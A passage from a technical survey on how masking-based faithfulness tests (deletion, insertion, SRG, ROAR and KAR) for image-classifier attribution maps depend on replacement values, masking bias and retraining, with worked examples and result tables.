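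Token dropping accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage. Even with black patches, ViT-S showed far less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy under masking when its training had included images with greyed-out areas, so the difference between the two architectures partly reflects how these particular models were trained.

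Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, give evidence that transformers may need retraining. They blocked all attention to the removed patches, which keeps those patches from influencing the output, much as dropping them would. Without extra training, the class probabilities stayed close to those for the full image while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but differed more and more as further patches were removed. The probabilities should change somewhat, because the missing patches held information. But they changed less in models fine-tuned on randomly masked images, so part of the change was avoidable.

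Jain and colleagues mostly recorded whether the top class changed, while Covert and colleagues compared the probabilities of all classes. A deletion score also changes when a probability falls but the top class stays the same. The evidence for token dropping without retraining is therefore stronger for tests that count changed predictions than for deletion scores at high removal fractions.

Covert and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, zeroing patches worked about as well as blocking attention to them. Training on incomplete images seems to matter more than exactly how the patches are removed.

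Later work applies token dropping in other settings. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) drops one of the 196 tokens at a time, which keeps the input close to a full image but can miss a patch whose information also appears elsewhere. *SpurLens* (2025) drops image tokens in models that handle both images and text. One of these, Qwen2-VL, merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring tokens, so the smallest removable area is 28 by 28 pixels. Blocking attention in such models may cause its own distortions, as *See What You Are Told* (2025) acknowledges of its experiment on LLaVA-1.5.

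Layer masking does something similar for convolutional networks. Before applying each filter, it fills a narrow border around the visible region with averages of the neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge. It then passes on an updated mask marking the cells that received any visible input, and the final average includes only those cells. With a random half of the patches missing, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70% without retraining.

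Layer masking also improved LIME maps. Greying out each map's top 20 patches left accuracy at 0.334 for maps made with layer masking and 0.701 for maps made with black patches. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the map found patches the network relied on.

### A network with known important pixels

None of these experiments can measure how far a masking test's results are from the truth, because nobody knows which pixels a trained ResNet uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. Their images contain four coloured shapes on a nearly black background (red, green and blue values of 20 each). The network counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most common one. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the prediction equally, every pixel of another shape's colour counts against it, and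 the background has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues then added what they call the unseen data effect. Extra channels output zero for the four shape colours and the background, but any other colour switches them on, and they feed into the counters through random connections. For the masking tests, the researchers replaced pixels with pure black. A person can hardly distinguish this from the background, but it switches on the extra channels and makes the network's counts wrong.

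They ranked eight attribution methods by how well their maps matched the truth, and again by each of three masking tests. One of these tests, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of $N$ pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with the sum of the removed pixels' attribution scores. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking based on the truth, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

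| Test | With the unseen data effect | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The direction is plausible, but the exact figures are unreliable. The rankings in the appendix give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the effect, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it. The appendix also appears to define the ground truth differently for the two conditions, counting only pixels that favour the prediction in one and all relevant pixels in the other. With only eight methods, a few changes in rank can change a correlation substantially.

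A second hand-built network gives clearer results. It counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number. Because the background is black, blacking out a white pixel removes it without introducing anything new. The correlations were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N, and they can be reproduced from the printed rankings. The comparison included a random map and a constant one, which are easy to place last, and the task was different. Still, the result shows that masking tests can recover the true order almost perfectly when the replacement value is neutral for the model.

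### Measuring and correcting the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in medical models, including a vision transformer that looks for tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches in one scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

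$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for masked inputs. If a model classifies half of the intact scans as tumours but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19. The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changes 20 predictions from tumour to healthy and 20 from healthy to tumour, the shares don't change and the bias is zero. It can also count a reasonable change as bias, because a model should predict fewer tumours when the masks hide some of them.

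Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores $z$ to $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one, preferably with a separate fit for each removal fraction. MCal often reduced the bias more than blocking attention or fine-tuning the whole model, though fine-tuning did better on the brain scans. MCal also improved LIME maps for the brain scans on sufficiency, the test that keeps only the top-ranked features.

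MCal is trained to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may reduce the drop in output that a deletion score is meant to measure. Sridhar and colleagues also fitted it on random masks, whereas masking based on an attribution map may remove one solid block.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct only the model's confidence. Suppose a tester values a set of features $S$ by how much it lowers the model's average loss compared with a fully masked input. They prove that, for the usual classification loss, this value has three parts:

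$$v(S) = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information}(S) - \text{calibration error}(S)$$

The baseline bias comes from the fully masked input and is the same for every $S$. The information term measures how much the model's output reveals about the true class when only $S$ is visible. Calibration error is the mismatch between the model's confidence and how often it is right. Two sets of features can carry the same information and still get different values if the calibration error is larger on one of them.

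ReCalX divides the raw class scores by a number fitted separately for each range of removal fractions, using 200 validation images. This reduces overconfidence and can change a deletion score, but it never changes the order of the classes. If black patches cause the model to classify a flatworm as a crossword, ReCalX can lower the probability assigned to "crossword" but can't make "flatworm" the top class again.

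## How the replacement value decides which method wins

Black was a neutral replacement value for the hand-built counting network, but nobody knows which value is neutral for a trained image classifier, so testers usually pick one by convention. Changing the value can change which attribution method ranks first, even when the classifier, photographs and maps stay the same.

### Eleven ways to fill the same pixels

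Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, then recalculated the deletion scores with different replacement values. They used eleven such values across their experiments, including plain colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequency components.

The deletion ranking changed so much from one replacement to another that they consider it unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking was much steadier over 14,000 maps. On a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 maps, deletion was about as unstable as on the ResNet50, and insertion depended more on the replacement than it did on the ResNet50.

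Picard and colleagues argue that insertion isn't the safer test, although the discussion above might suggest it is, at least for convolutional networks. Part of their case comes from a model simple enough to work out by hand.

### A linear model with two features

Take a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the tester overwrites feature $i$ with zero, the output falls by $w_i x_i$. Picard and colleagues define the deletion score here as the sum of the outputs after each removal. For $d$ features removed in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, this gives

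$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

The first feature removed has the largest multiplier because its absence affects every later step. Removing the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ first therefore gives the lowest score. Gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, produces this order. So do integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, if they also use zero as their reference. The plain gradient ranks features by $w_i$ alone, and so does SmoothGrad, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

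Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, the values are 0.2 and 2, and $b$ is zero. The output is 2.6, with 0.6 coming from feature 1 and 2 from feature 2. Gradient times input ranks feature 2 first, and removing the features in that order gives outputs of 0.6 and 0, for a score of 0.6. The plain gradient ranks feature 1 first, which gives outputs of 2 and 0, for a score of 2, so gradient times input wins with the lower score.

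Picard and colleagues then consider a tester who adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of overwriting it. The output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the feature's original value, so only the weights matter. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are now optimal, but those methods rank the features in the reverse of the best order. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and the lowest deletion score comes from disturbing the smallest weight first. Their proof sorts the features as it does for zero replacement, although zeroing subtracts a contribution and this noise adds one.

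In the example, the plain gradient's order gives average outputs of 4.1 and 4.6, for a total of 8.7. The reverse order gives 3.1 and 4.6, for a total of 7.7. The plain gradient's order would be optimal if the noise had a negative mean, and all orders would tie on average if the mean were zero.

Their broader point still holds, because the choice of a fixed replacement value can also reverse the best order. If the tester replaces feature $i$ with $r$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r)$, so the best order depends on $r$. In the example, feature 1 should come first whenever $r$ is below −0.7.

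| What the tester does to a removed feature | Score, feature 1 first | Score, feature 2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites it with 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Feature 2 first |
| Overwrites it with −1 | −5.0 | −4.4 | Feature 1 first |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 (average) | 8.7 | 7.7 | Feature 2 first |
| Adds noise between −1 and 0 (average) | 1.7 | 2.7 | Feature 1 first |

Negative replacement values are common in practice. Black becomes negative when the image pipeline subtracts the mean colour, so switching from grey patches to black ones can reverse the best ranking. Out-of-distribution inputs can't explain this reversal in a linear model, which responds to a change in a feature in the same way whatever the rest of the input looks like. The rankings differ because one measures the effect of changing each pixel to grey and the other measures the effect of changing it to black.

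An attribution method has an advantage when its reference matches the test's replacement value. For a linear model, integrated gradients with reference $r$ gives each feature a score of $w_i(x_i - r)$. Ranking the features by these scores produces the best possible order for a deletion test that fills with $r$.

### Why insertion rankings look stable

For a linear model, the same rankings are optimal for deletion and insertion, so insertion ought to depend on the replacement value just as much. Picard and colleagues think it looks stable on the ResNet50 because the test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is far from anything the network saw in training. A map scores well if adding pixels in its order gets the network out of this state in a few steps, and the same maps may do that well whatever the replacement value. This would fit the earlier finding that Grad-CAM,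 which highlights solid blobs, has much better insertion scores than integrated gradients, which highlights scattered pixels.

They measure how unusual an image is for the network by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the nearest representation of a training image. They mark the steps over which each curve accumulates 80% of its area. Most of those steps use images far from the training data for insertion, but close to it for deletion.

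Picard and colleagues describe this as 80% of the insertion score coming from out-of-distribution images. But they chose 80% as the cut-off for the area, so it doesn't measure how much of the area is out-of-distribution. The distance also has no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images.

The direction of counting may also exaggerate the contrast. If they add up the area from the first step, as their description suggests, deletion starts at the intact photograph and insertion at the empty canvas. Suppose the output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 during deletion and rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during insertion. Deletion then reaches 80% of its area after 55% of the steps, which cover only the less damaged images, while insertion needs 89% of the steps, including all the most damaged images. This difference would appear even if the two tests used the same images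 in opposite orders.

However, the stability of the insertion ranking isn't evidence that the top-ranked maps are faithful. Insertion begins with very unfamiliar images, and a ranking can be stable because every replacement value distorts it in the same way. It may also be stable because the insertion scores are more spread out. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ResNet50, the insertion scores of eleven methods spanned a range five times as wide as that of their deletion scores. If a new replacement value moves every score by a few hundredths, it can easily reorder methods that are close together on deletion without changing the insertion ranking.

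### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value to remove the information in the masked region and keep the image close to the training distribution. They measure removal by tracking the classifier's raw class scores, averaged over many photographs, as the replacement covers more of the image. Lower scores mean that less evidence for any class remains. They measure distribution shift with the same nearest-neighbour distance as above.

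None of the ordinary replacements did well on both measures. Those that lowered the class scores most also pushed the images furthest from the training data, while those that kept the images closer to the training data left more information in them.

Inpainting uses a generative model that can fill the masked area with something realistic, but the model bases the fill on the rest of the photograph, so it may restore the evidence that the tester was trying to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, the tester masks it, and the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a bad deletion score. If the tester masks the dog instead, the model may paint snow there too, which adds evidence. In another of their examples, a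 scattered mask and a more structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, so the two maps behind them would get similar deletion scores.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, are more favourable to inpainting. They masked regions of ImageNet photographs at random and recorded how long the classifier kept a high probability for its original class. A diffusion model, which generates realistic image content, preserved this probability better than four simpler replacements. They take a slow decline as a sign that the classifier can still use the visible regions properly. Picard and colleagues would suspect the filled regions still contain information about the class.

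Both could be true, and random masks can't easily distinguish them. Blücher and colleagues have some independent support, because on a vision transformer, diffusion filling gave nearly the same results as leaving the masked patches out, with similar hidden activations. Leaving a patch out adds no content, so the diffusion model was probably not adding much that affected the predictions on those images. But a random mask leaves bits of snow visible all over the picture, while masking guided by an attribution map may remove all of the snow. The result then depends heavily on whether the replacement puts it back.

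Picard and colleagues instead generate a separate replacement image for each classifier. They search for an image that produces no activity in the penultimate layer, just before the final class scores. Writing $f_\ell$ for the network up to that layer, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the inverse Fourier transform, $r$ for the average magnitude of each frequency in the dataset, and $\varphi$ for the phases, they solve

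$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Fixing the magnitudes gives the image roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph, and the search changes only how the frequencies line up. If the search succeeded completely, the final layer would receive only zeros and the class scores would equal that layer's built-in constants. The images looked very different across the nine models they tried, which supports their view that no single replacement is empty for every network.

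This replacement removed more information than the ordinary ones while staying closer to the training data. The result is encouraging but partly built into the test, because both measures depend on the network's internal activity, which the search acts on directly. An image with zero activity is only as close to the training data as the least active training image is to zero, which may not be very close. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image.

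A better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate. In a linear model, the best ranking depends on this replacement image just as it would on a black or grey one. Checking the ranking would require a model whose important features are known, such as the networks that Zhang and colleagues built by hand.

### The reliability checks of 2019

Researchers had noticed the problem well before this. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. They replaced up to 100 pixels, one at a time, with either the dataset mean or random colours.

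The comparison included the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, with an edge detector as a control. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over the possible combinations of other features.

With most-relevant-first removal, gradient times input came first when the replacement was the mean colour, but SHAP came first when the replacement was random colours. With least-relevant-first removal, both replacements gave the same ranking, which was the reverse of the most-relevant-first ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector ignores the model, so its high place in a stable ranking is a good reason to distrust stability on its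 own.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the prediction. Least-relevant-first removal takes these pixels first, which should help the prediction, but the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, leaving little room for improvement. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, methods with negative scores did better than random removal.

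To see whether the tests ranked methods consistently from one image to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. The highest alpha for any test was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The edge detector raised this value because it was easy to rank consistently. Without it, alpha for the same test was 0.37, and with random colours it was 0.13.

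Low agreement means that the best method on average may be a poor choice for a particular image. It doesn't prove that a test is wrong, because one method may really explain photographs of frogs better while another does better on trucks. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and dataset, and they present their results as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Combining the two removal orders

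Blücher and colleagues tried to get a consistent ranking by using both removal orders. They built 40 versions of the test by combining five replacements, four region sizes and two ResNet50s. They used each version to rank six attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs. Across the 40 versions, removing the most relevant regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23.

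Three of the methods are enough to illustrate the problem, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a close relative of deep Taylor decomposition. The replacement is either a patch from another training photograph or content generated by the diffusion model.

| Place | Patches from other photographs, most relevant first | Patches from other photographs, least relevant first | Diffusion model, most relevant first | Diffusion model, least relevant first |
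|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks either first or last, and changing the replacement value or the removal order is enough to switch it between the two.

Of everything they varied, the replacement had the most influence on $R$, the area under the curve when they removed regions in random order. Changing the replacement typically moved $R$ by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. The model still made a visible difference, even between the two ResNet50s. One was trained with much heavier image augmentation and largely ignored plain patches.

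The value of $R$ limits how well each removal order can separate good maps from bad ones. If the replacement is so destructive that $R$ is 0.1, even a perfect map can improve on random removal by at most 0.1 under most-relevant-first removal, so good and bad maps get similar scores. Under least-relevant-first removal, the possible improvement is up to 0.9. If $R$ is 0.8, the limit for most-relevant-first removal rises to 0.8. In the experiments, the gaps between methods followed this pattern, with a correlation with $R$ of 0.88 for most-relevant-first removal and −0.92 for least-relevant-first.

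Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over random removal. Write $A_{\text{MoRF}}$ and $A_{\text{LeRF}}$ for the areas under the two curves. Their measure, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is

$$\text{SRG} = (R - A_{\text{MoRF}}) + (A_{\text{LeRF}} - R) = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

This equals insertion minus deletion when both use the same replacement value, because removing the least relevant features first produces the insertion images in reverse order. $R$ cancels out, and the highest possible score is always 1.

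SRG produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate removal orders, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions fell to 0.0005, from 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders. Cancelling $R$ makes scores easier to compare across versions, but it can't explain the steadier rankings, because $R$ is the same for every method within a version and subtracting it doesn't change their order. The rankings probably became steadier because one removal order can separate the methods when the other can't.

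They also measured the advantage that the linear model predicts for matching replacements. In a test that filled regions from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when calculated with the same kind of filling and 0.40 when calculated with the mean colour. Matching the test raised the score, but Shapley values beat LRP, which had 0.35, with either replacement.

Picard and colleagues tried SRG with 12 attribution methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 maps on a ResNet50V2, and the ranking still changed with the replacement. They think Blücher and colleagues found more stable rankings because that study left out replacements that remove a lot of information. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the two groups measure removal differently. A patch from another photograph quickly lowers the probability of the original class, so it counts as destructive by Blücher and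 colleagues' measure. But it also adds evidence for other classes, so the raw class scores that Picard and colleagues average may stay high.

A ranking of 12 methods has more close neighbours that can swap places than a ranking of six and a random control, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable. SRG can't correct for a replacement that harms some maps more than others. If black squares look like a crossword when scattered but not when they form a block, both removal orders may be biased, and subtracting one area from the other may not remove the bias.

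Møller and colleagues found a stable ranking in a smaller comparison. They used insertion minus deletion to test three methods on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The order never changes, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. A fourth method with a score between them could easily rank differently depending on the replacement. Ra-NEM was trained with all three kinds of replacement, so its consistency is less surprising than it would be for a method that wasn't trained with them.

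### Choosing the settings to suit a method

If the ranking depends on the settings, a researcher can choose settings that favour a preferred method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With uniform noise as the replacement, the gradient had the best deletion-style score, 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP, where lower is better. With blur, LRP had the best score, 19.31 against 22.96 for the gradient. Both replacements are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to object to either.

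They then searched 18 combinations of replacement, region size and score normalisation. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods they tested come first, though sometimes by less than half a point. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first even in the settings they chose to favour its rivals. Its lead fell from about 4 points to less than half a point in the settings chosen for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, but hardly changed in those chosen for LRP.

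As a remedy, they propose ranking the methods separately under every reasonable combination and averaging the ranks. A method is then less likely to win because of one lucky choice, but this takes many more runs, and researchers must still decide which combinations are reasonable. Schinagl and colleagues use a version that takes less computation, averaging their scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. Unlike averaging ranks, averaging raw scores gives more weight to whichever replacement produces the largest score differences between methods.

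Neither kind of average can remove a distortion that all the chosen replacements share. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, are more cautious. They hold that any such score depends on the replacement values, regions and removal order used to compute it, and they use these scores only as complementary evidence of what a model relies on.

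## ROAR on ImageNet: retraining after removal

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) deals with unfamiliar replacement values by training a new classifier on the masked images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the test in a 2018 workshop paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, and Hooker and colleagues published an expanded version at NeurIPS in 2019.

### The procedure

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on three sets of photographs: ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images; Birdsnap, which covers bird species; and Food-101, which covers dishes. They used the ResNet-50 architecture throughout. For each attribution method, the steps are:

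1. Train a network on the unmodified training images.
2. Use it to compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image. Each map explains the raw score of the class the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is correct.
3. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores, and choose a removal fraction of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
4. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
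5. Train a new network on the modified training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
6. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.
7. Do steps 4 to 6 again for the other removal fractions.

Lower accuracy is a better result for the method, because it means the method found pixels that the new network needed. Nobody knows how far accuracy should fall when a given fraction of pixels is removed, so the tester can only compare one ranking with another. The controls were a random ranking and a Sobel edge filter, neither of which uses the model.

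### Two demonstrations of why they retrain

Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is harmless only if it contains no information about the class, and that a model can learn that the value is uninformative only from training images that contain it. Retraining doesn't make the whole mask harmless, however. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) later showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the arrangement of the grey pixels may still reveal the class.

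The 2019 paper supports the argument with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carry information about the class. It generates each example $x$ and its label $y$ as follows:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number $z$ determines the class. The fixed vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only those four features contain $z$. A second random number, $\eta$, shifts all 16 features by amounts set by the fixed vector $d$, and $\epsilon$ adds a little noise. All the random values come from a standard normal distribution.

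Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to this data by least squares and tested the correct feature ranking, a random one, and the correct one reversed. The reversed ranking removes the 12 uninformative features first, so they call it the worst possible estimate. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, which made it look good. With ROAR, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone, and fell only as the four informative ones were removed.

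The experiment shows clearly that the two tests measure different things, but less clearly that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer. The disturbance $\eta$ is much stronger than the signal and is also present in the 12 uninformative features, so a model can use them to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. The 12 features carry no information about the class by themselves, but the model does rely on them.

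In a version with three features, let $x_1 = 0.2z + \eta$, $x_2 = 0.1z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$. If each feature also has a tiny amount of separate noise, the least-squares model is very close to $5(x_1 - x_3)$, which equals $z$ and so gives the right class almost every time. If a map ranks $x_3$ first and the tester replaces it with its mean, zero, the original model computes $5x_1 = z + 5\eta$, and its accuracy drops to about 56%, barely better than guessing. A retrained model switches to $10(x_1 - x_2)$, which also equals $z$, so its accuracy hardly changes.

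By ROAR's standard, ranking $x_3$ first is a mistake. But the original model gives $x_3$ as large a weight as $x_1$ and fails without it, so it should rank highly in a faithful map. In the 16-feature dataset, 12 features share this role and each typically matters less, but the same reasoning applies. Although the reversed ranking is the worst guide to where the class information is, it may not be the worst guide to what the model uses.

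In the other demonstration, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet image with the mean colour. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. New networks trained on the modified images reached 63.53%, and still reached 45.40% when 99% of the pixels were replaced.

The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information for an accuracy of at least 63.53%. Lost information can explain at most 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and it must have lost the rest because it could not use such strange images. This is good evidence that accuracy without retraining poorly measures what a mask has removed. It also shows how redundant photographs are, since a scattered tenth of the pixels is roughly a low-resolution copy of the whole picture.

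### The rankings of 2019

Hooker and colleagues tested gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and in averaged versions (SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad) that combined the maps for 15 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that the retrained networks classified correctly. The last three rows show results for the averaged versions of plain gradients.

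| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.94 | 71.61 | 70.56 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.72 | 72.03 | 71.68 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 72.08 | 71.94 | 71.77 | 71.51 | 70.10 |
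| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 60.28 | 41.55 | 29.45 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods generally did no better than random removal, and at high removal fractions they did clearly worse. Hooker and colleagues write that these methods were worse at every fraction on every dataset, but their figures show that guided backpropagation beat random removal on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. The basic methods also did about as badly as the edge filter, or worse. On ImageNet, the edge filter did worse than random removal at every fraction, so beating it means little.

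Ordinary SmoothGrad needs 15 times as many gradient maps as the plain gradient, but the extra computation brought no reliable improvement. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods. When they chose which half of the pixels to remove, the retrained models reached accuracies of around 40%, compared with 69% for random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared had never appeared in a paper, though it was the default in the public SmoothGrad code.

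The same broad division held on the other datasets. Squaring or taking the variance worked best with plain gradients on ImageNet and Food-101, but with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap. There, removing the top 10% of the pixels reduced accuracy to about 39%, compared with 60% for random removal and 66.65% on clean images.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and got results consistent with the ImageNet ones for two of the basic methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. With both, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The same was true of DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

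### Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them

Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keep-and-retrain (KAR), which keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with the mean, and trains new networks. In this test, higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. They found that KAR separated the methods poorly, and concluded that it is easier to choose pixels that preserve accuracy than pixels whose removal destroys it. Their results support this for most fractions of pixels. When they kept half the pixels of the ImageNet photographs, every ranking gave an accuracy between 69% and 73%, whereas removing half the pixels in ROAR gave accuracies from 39% to 72%.

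The methods' results do differ when the images keep only 10% of their pixels, and they help explain why the basic methods did so badly in ROAR. ROAR at 90% removal keeps the bottom-ranked 10% of the pixels, while KAR can keep the top-ranked 10%, and the two tests are otherwise identical. A good ranking should give high accuracy with the top pixels and low accuracy with the bottom ones.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, bottom 10% kept | Food-101, top 10% kept | Food-101, bottom 10% kept |
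|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 62.59 | 59.76 | 77.31 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |

With the basic methods and ordinary SmoothGrad, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels are about equally useful, and both are far more useful than random pixels. Keeping only the bottom 10% of the SmoothGrad ranking gives an accuracy of 65.02% on Birdsnap, almost as high as on the clean images.

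The likely reason is that these rankings use signed scores. A strongly negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score. The network is as sensitive to this pixel as to one with an equally large positive gradient, but the signed ranking puts the two at opposite ends. If the tester removes the top 90%, the pixels with the most negative gradients remain. The least important pixels probably have scores near zero and so fall in the middle of the ranking.

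This changes the meaning of the headline result, because the basic methods did find pixels more informative than random ones, but a signed ranking puts half of them in the wrong place in the removal order. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues had ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, so the plain gradient in the table above isn't quite the method they proposed.

Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring the scores before ranking, which has the same effect as ignoring their signs. Squaring made all three basic methods slightly better than random removal. With 90% of pixels removed, it improved the result for guided backpropagation by 8.43 points. The researchers concluded that a score's size may be a better indicator of a pixel's importance than its sign. In later work, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) mainly used squared maps for their own ROAR experiments in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*.

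Removing the signs doesn't fully explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do better, because squaring alone helped only slightly. Averaging the squared maps also makes them smoother, so masking the top-ranked pixels tends to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels. The smoother maps may better reflect what the network uses, but Song and colleagues found that blurrier maps tend to do better in ROAR even when the blurring adds no information about the model.

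The methods rank differently under KAR at the 10% mark. On ImageNet, keeping the top pixels from SmoothGrad-Squared gave 63.25% accuracy, about the same as keeping random pixels, while integrated gradients gave 70.38%. A compact patch of the object may contain less usable information than the same number of pixels spread over the picture, even if removing the patch lowers accuracy more.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

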